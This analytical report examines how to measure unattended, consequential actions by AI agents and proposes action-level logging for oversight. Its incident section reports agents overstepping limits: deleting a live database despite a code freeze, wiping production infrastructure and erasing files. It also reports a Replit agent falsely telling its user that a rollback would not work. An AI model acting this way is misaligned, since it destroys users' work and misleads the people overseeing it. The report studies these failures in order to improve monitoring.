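The share is low partly because the researchers counted every tool call, including those that only read a file or look up a record. In Waghmare and Sufi's list of tools, 62% change nothing. Of the 203 that do change something, they provisionally graded 115, or 57%, as irreversible in each tool's broadest use. That 57% doesn't contradict the 0.8%, because the list doesn't show how often anyone uses each tool and the grades are deliberately cautious. But if only calls that change something count as actions, the irreversible share must be higher than 0.8%, because the denominator would be smaller.

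Sampling individual calls also favours agents that make many of them. A coding agent that edits files 300 times adds 300 calls to the pool, while an agent that looks up one invoice and pays it adds two. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and most of its steps are easy to undo, so the sample probably contains a lower share of irreversible actions than a sample of whole jobs would.

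The model also couldn't distinguish live use from tests, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest calls, including much of the apparent data theft, were security exercises. If so, the calls rated riskiest overstate the danger of ordinary use. To protect privacy, the researchers removed clusters with too few calls or customers, so an unusual agent at a single hospital or power company would not appear among the clusters, however dangerous its work. The sample covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, before much of the recent growth in agents.

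### Which sessions did the damage

Irreversible mistakes are plausibly concentrated in directive sessions, because a short instruction leaves more room for misunderstanding. In a March submission to the US standards institute NIST, Anthropic (2026) gave the example of a user who tells an agent to delete the past month's emails and those from a particular person. The user means only emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either. Suppose the mailbox holds 600 emails from the last month and 900 from that person, with 40 in both groups. The agent would delete 1,460 emails when the user wanted only 40 deleted, and it would do so without exceeding its permissions. One more exchange, in which the agent told the user how many emails it was about to delete, would probably prevent the loss.

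The documented incidents only partly support this argument. Journalists and the people affected describe the sessions but don't reproduce them in full, so the labels suggested here are estimates of what a model following the 2025 instructions would choose.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, a task that Cross (2026) calls routine in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*. On 4 November 2026, Claude deleted his syllabus for the autumn term and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. Baude had asked for new page numbers, so he had not approved a deletion. When he objected, Claude blamed its own carelessness, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. He recovered the files because Dropbox, the storage service, kept earlier versions that Claude couldn't reach.

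The deletion was serious, but it could be undone because of Dropbox. Without Dropbox, a year's work would have been permanently lost. The request fits the directive label well because it gave one complete task, with little sign of discussion before the deletion. A model might choose another label because of the long argument afterwards, but that argument came too late to protect the files.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with the AI agent on Replit, a platform for writing and running software. He spent nine days instructing it to make a front end for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog. He discussed ideas with it as well as giving orders, and at the end of the eighth day he still seemed pleased with it, Tom's Hardware reported.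 He then told the agent to freeze the code, meaning it should change nothing. When he returned, it had deleted the live database.

Lemkin had approved no changes, and The Register's account in the AI Incident Database records that he had forbidden any without his permission. The agent then told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data by hand, and Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced that the rollback had worked after all.

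Nine days of discussion and correction would most likely count as task iteration, or as a feedback loop if Lemkin mostly reported errors. The freeze order might be labelled directive, but only if the platform had split the project into separate chats and the order had its own. The deletion was still unattended and consequential. The conversation did not prevent it, because the agent could still reach the live database after the order to stop.

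Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of live and development databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Each change would help a user who wrote one message as much as one who wrote hundreds.

The agent's false report about the rollback also matters for measurement, because a model judging reversibility from this transcript would find a clear statement that the data was gone for good. Lemkin didn't learn that the rollback worked until he tried it.

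**A course platform's infrastructure, early 2026.** Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers courses on data engineering. He was using Claude Code to move another of his websites to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He planned to move the existing site first, then its web address, and then test a new version before the final switch. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata) is his own account. Tom's Hardware reported that he had decided to let the new site share the course platform's infrastructure, and that Claude had advised against it.

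Grigorev managed the infrastructure with Terraform, a tool that can create or destroy a whole setup of servers, networks and databases with one command. A small mistake in setting up a new laptop left the tool unable to distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. The agent ran the command to destroy the duplicates, and it removed the live network, services and database, along with the snapshots Grigorev would have used for recovery. Fortune (2026) wrote that everything seemed normal to him until he realised the destruction had begun. He was there, and he may have let the command run, but he believed the agent was tidying up duplicates. He eventually restored the database, and the title of his account puts the lasting cost at 10% more for AWS.

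Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* presents the loss as the end of a chain of small, reasonable-sounding decisions. The session was collaborative: Claude gave advice, Grigorev overruled it, and the work advanced in stages, so task iteration is again the most likely label. Of the three cases, this one came closest to an irreversible act, because the command destroyed both the data and its backups. It happened in a back-and-forth session with an expert present, whereas an ordinary storage service could reverse the loss caused by the one-line request about page numbers.

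Some owners never recover their data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an October 2026 case in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season. The backup reportedly failed too, and months of work were lost. Nobody was watching the agent, but an unsupervised run can begin with a single sentence or a week of planning, so calling the conversation directive is still a guess.

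Three or four cases reported in the press can show that a collaborative session may end in a serious unattended deletion, but not how often this happens. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents from two public databases by how much the person was involved when things went wrong. Low autonomy meant that the user took part in each contribution the system made, and high autonomy meant that the system led while the user delegated, approved or observed. All twelve types of failure they identified occurred at both levels.

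This is some evidence against treating close involvement as protection, but it doesn't show that involvement makes no difference. Wang and colleagues found that the high-autonomy incidents included irreversible actions and harm to people who had never used the agent. The incidents come from public reports, which overrepresent dramatic losses and omit mistakes that users caught and sessions in which nothing went wrong. The researchers could sort autonomy into only two levels, because the reports seldom recorded what an agent needed approval for, whether it was running in the background, or how much it could access.

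## Can the directive share stand in for a count of unattended consequential actions?

The deleted databases made the news because the losses were dramatic. Most conversations counted in the directive share are ordinary, so ordinary cases are a better test of that share.

### Six ordinary cases

A technical writer asks a chat model to put her notes into Markdown and copies the result. A student asks for an essay and hands it in unread. A developer spends an afternoon building a checkout page with a coding agent, correcting it as she goes. The agent then publishes the page under auto-approve while she is in a meeting. A wholesaler's agent runs every night and emails price quotes to customers who have asked for them. An insurer's program files each incoming message with the department a model assigns it to, and staff check one message in twenty the next day. A landlord asks for a clause on ending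 a lease early and pastes it into the contract without reading it.

The labels in the table are estimates of what a model would choose under the 2025 instructions.

| Case | Likely label | Did the system act? | Was the action unattended? | Would a mistake be consequential? | Does it pass all three tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes formatted | Directive | No | No action | No | No |
| Essay handed in unread | Directive | No, the student handed it in | No action | Yes, for the student | No |
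| Checkout page put live after a long exchange | Task iteration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quotes emailed overnight | Directive | Yes | Yes | Yes, customers may hold the firm to a price | Yes |
| Messages sorted, one in twenty checked | Directive | Yes, if program and model count as one system | Yes, because staff check afterwards | Seldom | Seldom |
| Lease clause pasted unread | Directive | No, the landlord pasted it | No action | Yes | No |

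Five of the six cases are probably directive, and only one of those five clearly passes all three tests. The directive label also misses the checkout page, because an afternoon of corrections counts as task iteration however the session ends. I chose the cases to show different ways the label can go wrong, so these proportions don't generalize.

Missing the checkout page is the more worrying error, because someone who looks for danger only in directive conversations would never examine it. If the developer had read the final version and approved the deployment, the action would have been attended, but the afternoon of corrections would have produced the same label.

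The insurer's program is the hardest case to classify. Suppose it handles 10,000 messages a day and misfiles 2% of them. Staff check 500 messages and find about ten of the 200 mistakes. That is enough to estimate the error rate and to notice if it doubles, but the other 190 messages stay in the wrong place until somebody finds them. Most of these mistakes delay a customer by a day. Sending a report of a gas leak to the billing team could do far more harm, and it would have the same label as the minor mistakes.

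The essay and the lease clause fall outside the count for the same reason as the shop owner's unread refusals. The landlord may still lose a court case over a clause he never read, which is worse than most misquoted prices. A looser definition could include such cases, but the directive share would be no better a guide to them, because a landlord who went through the clause with a solicitor would leave the same transcript as one who never read it.

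### Writers who treat the share as a warning

*INTEL-15* (2026), a bulletin from the security firm FIR Risk, treats the figures as a sign of danger. It cites the rise in the directive share from 27% to 39% and the 77% automation share in business traffic, and concludes that "the human is leaving the loop". It says that people who collaborate with an AI system review its output and catch errors, including security errors, while an agent given a whole task decides for itself which software libraries to use, how to handle logins and what data to read. The result may go live before anyone has checked it. The bulletin estimates that a developer working with AI makes perhaps dozens of such decisions a day and reviews most of them, while a large set of automated agents makes thousands.

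The worry is reasonable for the systems the bulletin discusses. Companies often build programs that act on a model's text, so a high automation share in business traffic is better evidence of action than the same share in a chat app. But the figures are weaker evidence than the bulletin suggests. The 77% includes feedback loops, so it isn't a rate of full delegation. The bulletin states that automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time in enterprise settings, but Appel and colleagues reported that crossover for Claude.ai and had no earlier business figure for comparison. Anthropic had also already published the fall in the directive share to 32% when the bulletin appeared in April 2026.

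The bulletin recommends letting agents do low-impact work such as formatting on their own, and requiring a person's authorisation for deployments, access to credentials and changes to data pipelines. This advice in effect sorts tasks by the damage a mistake would do, and it doesn't depend on any of these numbers.

Other writers use the language of autonomy for single exchanges. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) reports how often a model completes a whole workflow perfectly in a single turn, and describes this as reflecting "autonomous task execution". The phrase does little harm in a paper about jobs, which finds that collaboration between users and AI outpaces purely autonomous work. But a reader concerned with accidents could take it to mean that the system acted alone, when the model may only have put text on a screen.

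People also draw a reassuring conclusion from the same labels. PYMNTS described the 52% of conversations labelled augmentation in November 2025 as conversations where users reviewed outputs and made the final decisions. The developer's afternoon on the checkout page would fall in that 52%, although she was in a meeting when the page went live.

Some policy writers measure autonomy without using conversation labels. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes grading the tasks in AI research by level of automation, from AL0 to AL5. It cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development and that no measured part of this work runs fully autonomously. The paper also links its measure to work by the research organisation RAND that treats an agent's autonomy as one of several factors that determine how much oversight the agent needs.

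### How large the overlap could be

Anthropic's February 2026 study of tool calls by business customers comes closer to counting unattended consequential actions than any conversation label does, because it examines individual uses of software. It found that 0.8% of 998,481 calls appeared irreversible and that 73% appeared to involve a person. The study's main text doesn't give the share of calls that appeared irreversible and had no person involved, and the two percentages show only that it is at most 0.8%.

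Since 73% is an upper limit on human involvement, at least 27% of the calls, or about 269,600, had no person involved as far as the transcripts show. About 7,990 calls were irreversible. The overlap between these two groups could range from zero, if a person was involved in every irreversible call, to 0.8% of the sample, if no person was involved in any of them.

If a share *a* of calls has one property and a share *b* has another, the share with both is at most the smaller of the two and at least *a* + *b* − 1, or zero if that sum is negative. Here 0.008 + 0.27 − 1 is negative, so the lower limit is zero.

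Multiplying the shares gives 0.008 × 0.27 = 0.00216, or about 0.22%, which is about 2,160 calls. This assumes that the two properties are independent, meaning that a person is as likely to be involved in an irreversible call as in any other. That assumption isn't warranted, so the true figure could be lower or higher.

The share of irreversible calls that run unattended would be lower if companies put their approval steps where mistakes are serious. It would be higher if irreversible calls come mostly from routine mailings such as meeting reminders, which agents sent largely on their own. It also depends on how complex the tasks behind the calls were, since human involvement ranged from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

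| Assumption about the irreversible calls | Share of them with no person | Overlap as a share of all calls | Number of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person was involved in every one | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Companies required approval for nearly all | 5% | 0.04% | about 400 |
| They resembled calls on the simplest tasks | 13% | 0.10% | about 1,040 |
| They resembled the average call (independence) | 27% | 0.22% | about 2,160 |
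| They resembled calls on the most complex tasks | 33% | 0.26% | about 2,640 |
| No person was involved in any | 100% | 0.8% | about 7,990 |

The overall 73% rate of human involvement can't show which row is right, because irreversible calls are so rare that moving from the top row to the bottom one would change that rate by less than a percentage point. The middle rows also assume that the model detected people correctly. If the true share of calls without a person were 40%, assuming independence would give about 3,200 irreversible calls without a person. Even the ceiling is approximate, because 0.8% is rounded and could mean anywhere from about 7,500 to 8,500 calls.

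This is also not a range for unattended consequential actions, because the irreversible calls include harmless reminders and leave out serious but reversible damage. Some of the 73% may have been unattended too, because Anthropic counted any person involved "in some way", which may include someone who looked only afterwards.

The directive share plays no part in this calculation. In business traffic from about the same period, the index labelled 64% of records directive, eighty times the 0.8% ceiling. The units differ, so the ratio isn't a measured error, but it suggests how far off someone could be if they used one figure to approximate the other.

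### One session, two hundred actions

A session in which an agent makes 200 tool calls counts once in a sample of conversations and 200 times in a sample of calls. This difference affects figures from both kinds of sample.

Suppose a firm's staff and software hold 100 conversations with AI systems in a week. Forty are directive. Of these, 39 are chats that return text, and one is an instruction that starts an overnight agent, which emails price quotes to 50 customers. The other 60 are collaborative, with 59 chats and one coding session. The coding agent makes 200 tool calls, and the last one puts a new checkout page live with nobody watching. If the chats use no tools and each email takes one call, the firm has 250 tool calls and 51 unattended consequential actions.

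| Week | Directive share of conversations | Tool calls | Unattended consequential actions | Those actions as a share of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 40% | 250 | 51 | 20% |
| Thirty chat users stop refining answers and ask only once | 70% | 250 | 51 | 20% |
| The overnight agent's list grows to 500 customers | 40% | 700 | 501 | 72% |
| The coding agent makes 2,000 calls, mostly to read files | 40% | 2,050 | 51 | 2% |

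The directive share rises by 30 points in the second week, though nothing becomes more dangerous, and stays the same in the third, when the number of risky actions grows nearly tenfold. In the last row, the agent reads more files before deploying the same page, which lowers the risky share of tool calls without reducing the risk. The published 0.8% could therefore fall over time just because agents make more harmless calls.

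Real sessions also vary in how much activity a prompt starts. Anthropic's study of Claude Code found that a typical prompt from someone it rated a novice at the task set off about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with about twelve actions and 3,200 words for an expert. The difference appeared within every kind of work and at every level of task value. Two people who each type one instruction would get the same label if it were based on how much they type, even if one of them had started more than twice as much activity.

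In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, the economists Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why the amount of work behind each human check may grow. They model production as a sequence of steps that a firm gives either to people or to AI. A step is augmented if a person verifies the AI's output, and automated if the output goes directly into the next AI step. A chain is a run of AI steps with a single human check at the end. In their example, a data scientist has AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and then checks only the report. The first two steps are automated and the third is augmented, but the data scientist experiences all three as one task.

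The check takes the same effort however long the chain is, so adding a step saves the firm a check but lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a chain of three succeeds about 86% of the time and a chain of ten about 60%. As models become more reliable, longer chains become worthwhile, and in the model the shift to them can be abrupt. A firm could then double the number of steps nobody looks at while its staff write the same number of messages and do the same number of checks.

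Demirer and colleagues are concerned with output that a person can accept or reject at the end. A person who rejects a bad report loses some time, but rejecting the final result doesn't undo an email sent or a table deleted in an earlier step. A chain that ends with a careful human check can therefore still contain an unattended consequential action. If the person and the AI discussed the final result over several rounds of corrections, that conversation would probably count as augmentation.

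### Measures that moved in different directions

If the directive share could stand in for a count of unattended consequential actions, the two should rise and fall roughly together. No published series provides that count, but there are some partial measures of how much agents do.

One comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute. Stein collected 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software, and classified each by whether it lets an agent read data, reason about data, or change something outside itself. Stein then estimated use from download counts for 3,854 tool packages.

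| Measure | What it covers | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation share | Claude.ai conversations | 49% (August 2025) | 45% (November 2025) |
| Directive share | Claude.ai conversations | 39% (August 2025) | 32% (November 2025) |
| Longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Interactive Claude Code sessions | Under 25 minutes (October 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
| Tools that change something, as a share of use | Downloads of public MCP tools | 27% (November 2024) | 65% (February 2026) |

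The longest turns nearly doubled in length in a period that began while the automation share was falling. The comparison is loose because chat users and programmers are different people using different products, the dates only partly overlap, and a long turn isn't necessarily an unattended one. It shows only that the two measures can diverge.

The contrast is sharper in Stein's figures, which cover a longer period. In late 2024 the directive share and the share of tool use that changes something were both 27%, by coincidence. By November 2025 the directive share was 32%, and by February 2026 the share of tool use that changes something was 65%. Stein's measure also has weaknesses. A download doesn't prove that any agent called the tool, and software tools accounted for 90% of downloads. Most tools that change something support medium-stakes work such as editing files. The data also don't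 show whether anyone was supervising, because Stein notes that an agent's autonomy depends on how someone configures it, not on which tools it has.

On Claude.ai, augmentation and Anthropic's autonomy score both rose slightly between November 2025 and February 2026. Both measures came from the same samples, so the pattern can't be explained by one covering programmers and the other covering chat users.

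The automation share of business traffic fell sharply in the February 2026 data, even as Claude Code, which changes files and runs commands, made up more of the sample. The fall may only reflect how the labelling splits up programming jobs, but a reader who used the share to measure how often agents act alone would have concluded that the risk was falling.

Coding work was also leaving the chat app. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the business traffic. It is unclear whether this raised or lowered the directive share on Claude.ai, since some of the departing users had been refining answers and others had been pasting in errors. But the Claude.ai series was losing much of the work in which AI systems most often act.

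Anthropic instead concluded that the August spike had overstated how fast use was shifting towards automation. The November fall came mainly from users going back to refining work with Claude. This reading makes sense for a study of jobs, because a person who refines a draft is still doing part of the work.

### Delegation as a habit

Defenders of the directive share can accept all of this and still argue that the share is a useful early sign. People who find that a chatbot handles whole tasks well may come to trust it and later let an agent act without asking. The directive share would then rise before unattended actions do, even if hardly any directive conversations contained one.

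Each link in this argument has some support. Appel and colleagues suggested that the 2025 rise may reflect growing confidence, and auto-approve became more common as Claude Code users gained experience. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

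Anthropic (2026) linked a survey of about 9,700 people to usage data, with up to 20 sessions each from Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code. People with a higher automation share thought AI could already do more of their work, and they expected it to do more still within a year. Anthropic offers two explanations. People who hand over whole tasks may see for themselves what the system can do, which would fit the idea that delegating builds trust, or people who already believe in the system may be more willing to hand tasks over.

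In the same survey, women's automation share was 7.3 points lower than that of men in similar occupations, and the share of their sessions in Claude Code was 6.3 points lower. People who delegate more whole tasks could also tend to use agents more, but the automation share includes the Claude Code sessions, so using an agent more may itself raise it. Women also made up only 12% of the sample.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) more directly examines willingness to delegate, through a survey of 289 US adults. Each participant judged nine tasks, each from a different area of life, such as travel, health or personal finance. People who trusted the agent more, or had already used AI for the task, wanted more of the task automated, as the argument from habit predicts.

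In their written answers, though, many participants wanted the agent to do most of the work while they kept oversight or the final decision. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that delegation combines execution, collaboration, leadership and authority. Someone can hand over the execution of a task and keep the authority, as the shop owner does when she asks for a finished reply and then sends it herself. So if people increasingly hand over execution, that is weak evidence that they will hand over authority too. The study also asked people only once what they would want in imagined situations, so it can't show whether their habits change.

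The main evidence against the early-sign argument is that long-standing Claude.ai users are less directive than newer ones. The newsletter The Business Engineer, summarising the March 2026 edition of the index, reports a gap of 8.7 percentage points. Anthropic acknowledged that this went against its hypothesis from the year before that automated use might be more typical of experienced users. Appel and colleagues had found a similar pattern between countries. After adjustment for the mix of tasks, people in countries with more Claude use per head delegated complete tasks less often and worked more collaboratively.

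Experienced users are less directive in the chat app but turn on auto-approve more often in Claude Code. If trust gained through experience drove both behaviours, both should rise with experience. Experienced users may instead have learned that a chatbot gives better answers after some back-and-forth, and that a coding agent works faster without interruptions.

This doesn't refute the argument. Early sign-ups may have been unusual from the start, and Anthropic can't see those who signed up a year ago and left. Newer users might also have arrived with more trust than earlier users had at the same stage, in which case the directive share could still be an early sign for the whole population.

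The argument could also be stronger for companies than for individuals. The insurer might begin by having the model suggest a department and a clerk confirm it, then remove the clerk after a few months without complaints. Its records would be directive from the start, so a high directive share would come before the unattended actions. But the share wouldn't change when the clerk left, so it wouldn't show when the unattended actions started.

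A good test would follow people who use both chat and Claude Code. It would measure the directive share of each person's chats over, say, three months, then record how often that person turned on auto-approve in Claude Code over the next three. It would have to adjust for occupation, type of task and time since sign-up. It would also need to check whether people who get used to an agent that doesn't ask for approval then become more directive in chat.

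Nobody appears to have published a comparison of people's automation shares with what they later allowed an agent to do. Anthropic seems to have most of the data. It calculated an automation share for each person in its June survey, and in its February study it tracked auto-approve by the number of sessions a user had completed. The survey's main text compares automation shares with people's opinions and expectations, but doesn't report what they later allowed an agent to do. Outside researchers would need Anthropic's help, since the public data don't follow individual users. The company has run a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of aggregate usage data, which may offer a route.

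Since auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026, running the agent without a permission prompt for each action no longer shows that a user has chosen to trust it. A test would have to use data from before the change or study another choice, such as whether users switch auto mode off.

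## How to record unattended consequential actions directly

A researcher needs a record of the actions themselves to learn whether people who delegate in chat later let agents act unchecked. A company or its regulator needs the same record to learn how often the company's agents do something serious with nobody watching. The record has to start from the logs of tools that can change something, because the conversation may not show what those tools did.

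### A row for each action

Each action gets one row, while calls that only read something need just a running total. One action may take several calls. If a browser agent clicks fifteen times to book a flight, the row should describe the booking. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a paper on technical systems for tracing and controlling agents, similarly says that linking mouse clicks to agents is probably infeasible and asks whether to link groups of actions instead. A single call can also have a large effect, so the row for a mass email should give the number of recipients.

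The table fills in one row for the wholesaler's agent that emails price quotes overnight. All the entries are illustrative.

| Field | Illustrative entry | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and change | Email tool; sent one customer a quote for £3,150 | The tool's log |
| Session | Nightly quotes, run of 3 November 2026, on a schedule the sales manager set in September | An identifier attached to every request in the run |
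| Setting | Live | The account the tool was connected to |
| Can the effect be undone? | No, the mail service sends at once | A grade from someone who knows the system |
| Loss if wrong | The firm may have to honour the price | The same person |
| Approved beforehand by | No person; a standing rule allows emails to existing customers | The agent's permission log |
| Took effect | 02:14 | The tool's log |
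| A person first looked | 08:40, sales clerk | The mailbox log |
| Result | Unattended and consequential | The entries above |

The approval field should record what allowed an action to go ahead, as well as whether it was approved. In the auto-review mode of the code editor Cursor, lists of permitted commands and sandboxes (closed-off environments that limit the damage a command can do) cover many commands, and a classifier judges those that need it. Cursor reports that the classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user. An action can therefore go ahead because of a list, a sandbox, a classifier or a person. If a person approved it, the row should also give the seconds between the prompt and the click, since Anthropic's paid testers mostly approved a dangerous command when one appeared.

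The two times show whether anybody looked before the effect, but not whether anybody could have. The row should therefore also list anyone who was on watch and how long they had to look. If nobody recorded this, the entry is "unknown".

### From rows to a rate

The session identifier shows which actions came from the same piece of work, including the work of sub-agents. A month's report line for the wholesaler could then read:

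> These illustrative figures cover only live use in November 2026. That month, 1,512 of 6,000 actions (25.2%) were unattended consequential actions, and they occurred in 34 of 900 sessions (3.8%). One agent took 1,500 of them. Approval is unknown for a further 300 actions.

The quote agent sent 50 emails on each of 30 nights, and the other twelve actions came from four sessions. Both percentages are correct, but someone estimating how many mistakes could get through needs the 25.2%, while a manager deciding which work to look at will find the 3.8% more useful. If all 300 unknown actions turned out to be unattended and consequential, the rate would be 30.2%, so the firm can publish a range of 25% to 30%. Leaving reads out of the denominator stops the rate from falling just because agents read more files.

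A large company can't grade every action by hand, and a simple random sample would miss most of the unattended consequential ones. At the rough rate of 0.22% suggested by Anthropic's tool-call figures, 1,000 randomly chosen calls would include about two. It is better to grade every payment, deletion, deployment and message to an outsider, and to sample the rest at random. Suppose the rest are 40,000 file edits, and the company examines 400 and finds two that were unattended and consequential. It would estimate 200 among all the edits, but with only two cases found, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 700.

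People without access to the logs can ask a company for the same report line, or sometimes for much less. Anthropic could give the share of calls in its February 2026 study that were irreversible and had nobody involved by adding one cell to a table, without collecting new data.

### Measurements that already start from actions

Three lines of research supply parts of such a record. Stein's study of published tools has the widest coverage. A Claude model classified the tools as reading, reasoning or acting tools. Fourteen people then labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model on 81% of them.

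The usage figures are less direct. Stein counted each download of a package of tools as one use of every tool in it. If a package has nine tools that read a calendar and one that adds an event, 100 downloads count as 900 uses for reading and 100 for acting, whichever tools the agents called. The measure of stakes is also indirect. It comes from a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people, so it rates the occupation a tool supports. A tool for doctors gets the rating for doctors even if it only processes images.

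The registry is valuable because it covers agents built on any company's models and shows changes early. In a trial with the UK's financial authorities, Stein tracked the number of packages with tools for making payments, which rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. A regulator could use this data to decide which firms to ask for action records. Stein suggests later versions might also distinguish actions by how reversible and consequential they are.

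Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried to judge an agent from its code without running it. They studied applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, and scored each as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes:

- actions, from conversation only to running any code
- environment, from tight limits to access to both the internet and the local machine
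- orchestration, meaning how far the developer fixes the agents' interactions in advance
- human-in-the-loop, from always consulting the user to never doing so
- observability, from dashboards for users to no logs at all

Some of these are easy to read from the code. For example, AutoGen's human input setting can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Even "always" doesn't prove that a person was attending, because an agent with an automatic reply set up may continue after a delay if the person doesn't respond.

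Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight got the highest score for actions because they could run arbitrary code, and seven got the highest score for human-in-the-loop. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the raters' agreement was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions. The low figure may be partly an artefact, since disagreement lowers the statistic sharply when nearly every case belongs in one category. Cihon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of scoring to developers adding their own tools or other frameworks.

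Code inspection can establish, before an agent has made any payments, that it has no step at which a person could approve one. It can't show how many payments the agent made, or whether a person happened to be watching. It also requires access to the code, which outsiders have for open-source projects but seldom for a company's own agents.

The third approach is to make agents' actions traceable. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three measures. Agent identifiers show that a request or message comes from an agent, and possibly which agent. Real-time monitoring flags problem behaviour as it happens. Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation, in more detail where the stakes are higher. An identifier on a request to another company's software can be as simple as an extra line in the request's header. A related paper, *IDs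 for AI Systems* (2024), proposes identifiers for single instances, such as one chat session, which are needed to link actions to sessions.

Chan and colleagues also described which logs each party could keep. The company that runs the agent for users can see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, while the provider of an email or payment tool sees only the requests it receives. They presented these as options that needed more study, and warned that records of what agents do may amount to records of their users' lives.

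*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information on 30 widely used agents and found that adoption was patchy at the end of 2025.

| Practice | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Publishes stable identification that websites can check | 7 |
| Signs its requests cryptographically | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |
| Presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
| No documented default for disclosing that it is an AI | 21 |
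| Gives users a detailed trace of its actions | 10 |

The index is based on documentation, not tests, so some agents may do more than their makers publish. In February 2026 the US standards institute NIST launched an agent standards initiative that covers identity, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026), and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identifying and authorising agents. But *AI Identity* (2026), a review from April, found that no technical standard covers the whole course of a delegation, from a person's instruction to what the last sub-agent does.

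### Obstacles and what to do about them

A company with its own agents can start keeping these records now. This is harder for a model provider, which sees far more actions but knows less about each.

Anthropic has no reliable way to group requests from its business customers into sessions. The customer's software has this information, so it could attach the same random number, which needn't identify anyone, to every request in a session. Requests from a sub-agent could also carry the parent agent's number. The best incentive for customers is probably fault tracing, since the session number would let them follow a bad payment back to the instruction that caused it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to single out valuable targets, which is a reason to change the numbers often.

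Review inside a customer's firm is harder to see. If a program drafts letters and a clerk approves them in the firm's own software, the provider sees only the drafting. The provider could let customers send a short message when someone approves or rejects an action, or ask a sample of customers how they review. Until then, it should report "no person visible" instead of "no person". Unseen reviewers lower the figure for human involvement, and cases where the model wrongly detects a person raise it, but nobody knows whether these errors cancel out.

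Privacy rules create a different gap because the minimum group sizes in Anthropic's study tend to hide rare, serious actions. Suppose three hospitals each have an agent that changes medication orders. A category for "hospital medication agents" would be too small to report, but the same actions could safely count towards a broad category fixed in advance, such as "irreversible, unattended, health". Categories that are still too small should be combined in an "other" row so that the total stays right. That row needs at least two categories, because readers could work out a single hidden count by subtraction.

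Chan and colleagues also suggest varying access by audience. The public might get totals, approved researchers might get records without names, and an investigator could get identifiable records after showing a compelling need.

Each company also sees only its own traffic, so a fall in one provider's count may mean that customers have moved to another. Companies could agree on common fields and let an outside body add up the results. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urges governments to support identifiers that show which developer is accountable and that outside researchers could analyse. It may be easier to count actions at the services that receive agents' requests. A payment service receives requests from agents built on every company's models, so it could count agents' payments across the whole market if agents identified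 themselves. Anthropic has called for more developers to publish evidence on how people use their agents, but that evidence will be hard to combine if each company defines an action differently.

The last obstacle is that models do most of the classifying, and when events are rare, even a small error rate can produce more false cases than true ones. Suppose 200 of 100,000 actions are unattended and consequential. A model that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 180 true cases and 998 false ones. The published rate would be about 1.2%, six times the true rate of 0.2%.

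If people have measured both error rates, a correction is possible:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here the corrected rate is (0.01178 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.002, or 0.2%, which is right. But if the false alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 1.1%, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 0.09% to 0.31%. Having people check all 1,178 flagged actions is safer and would leave only the 20 missed cases uncounted. Anthropic can't do this for its customers' data because of its privacy commitments, but the customers can do it for their own.

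Many fields don't need a model. Software logs can supply the tool's name, the times, the approval click and the live or test setting, so the model has to judge only the likely loss. Anthropic says it is investing in OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, to help users see what Claude Code is doing.

### What the law requires

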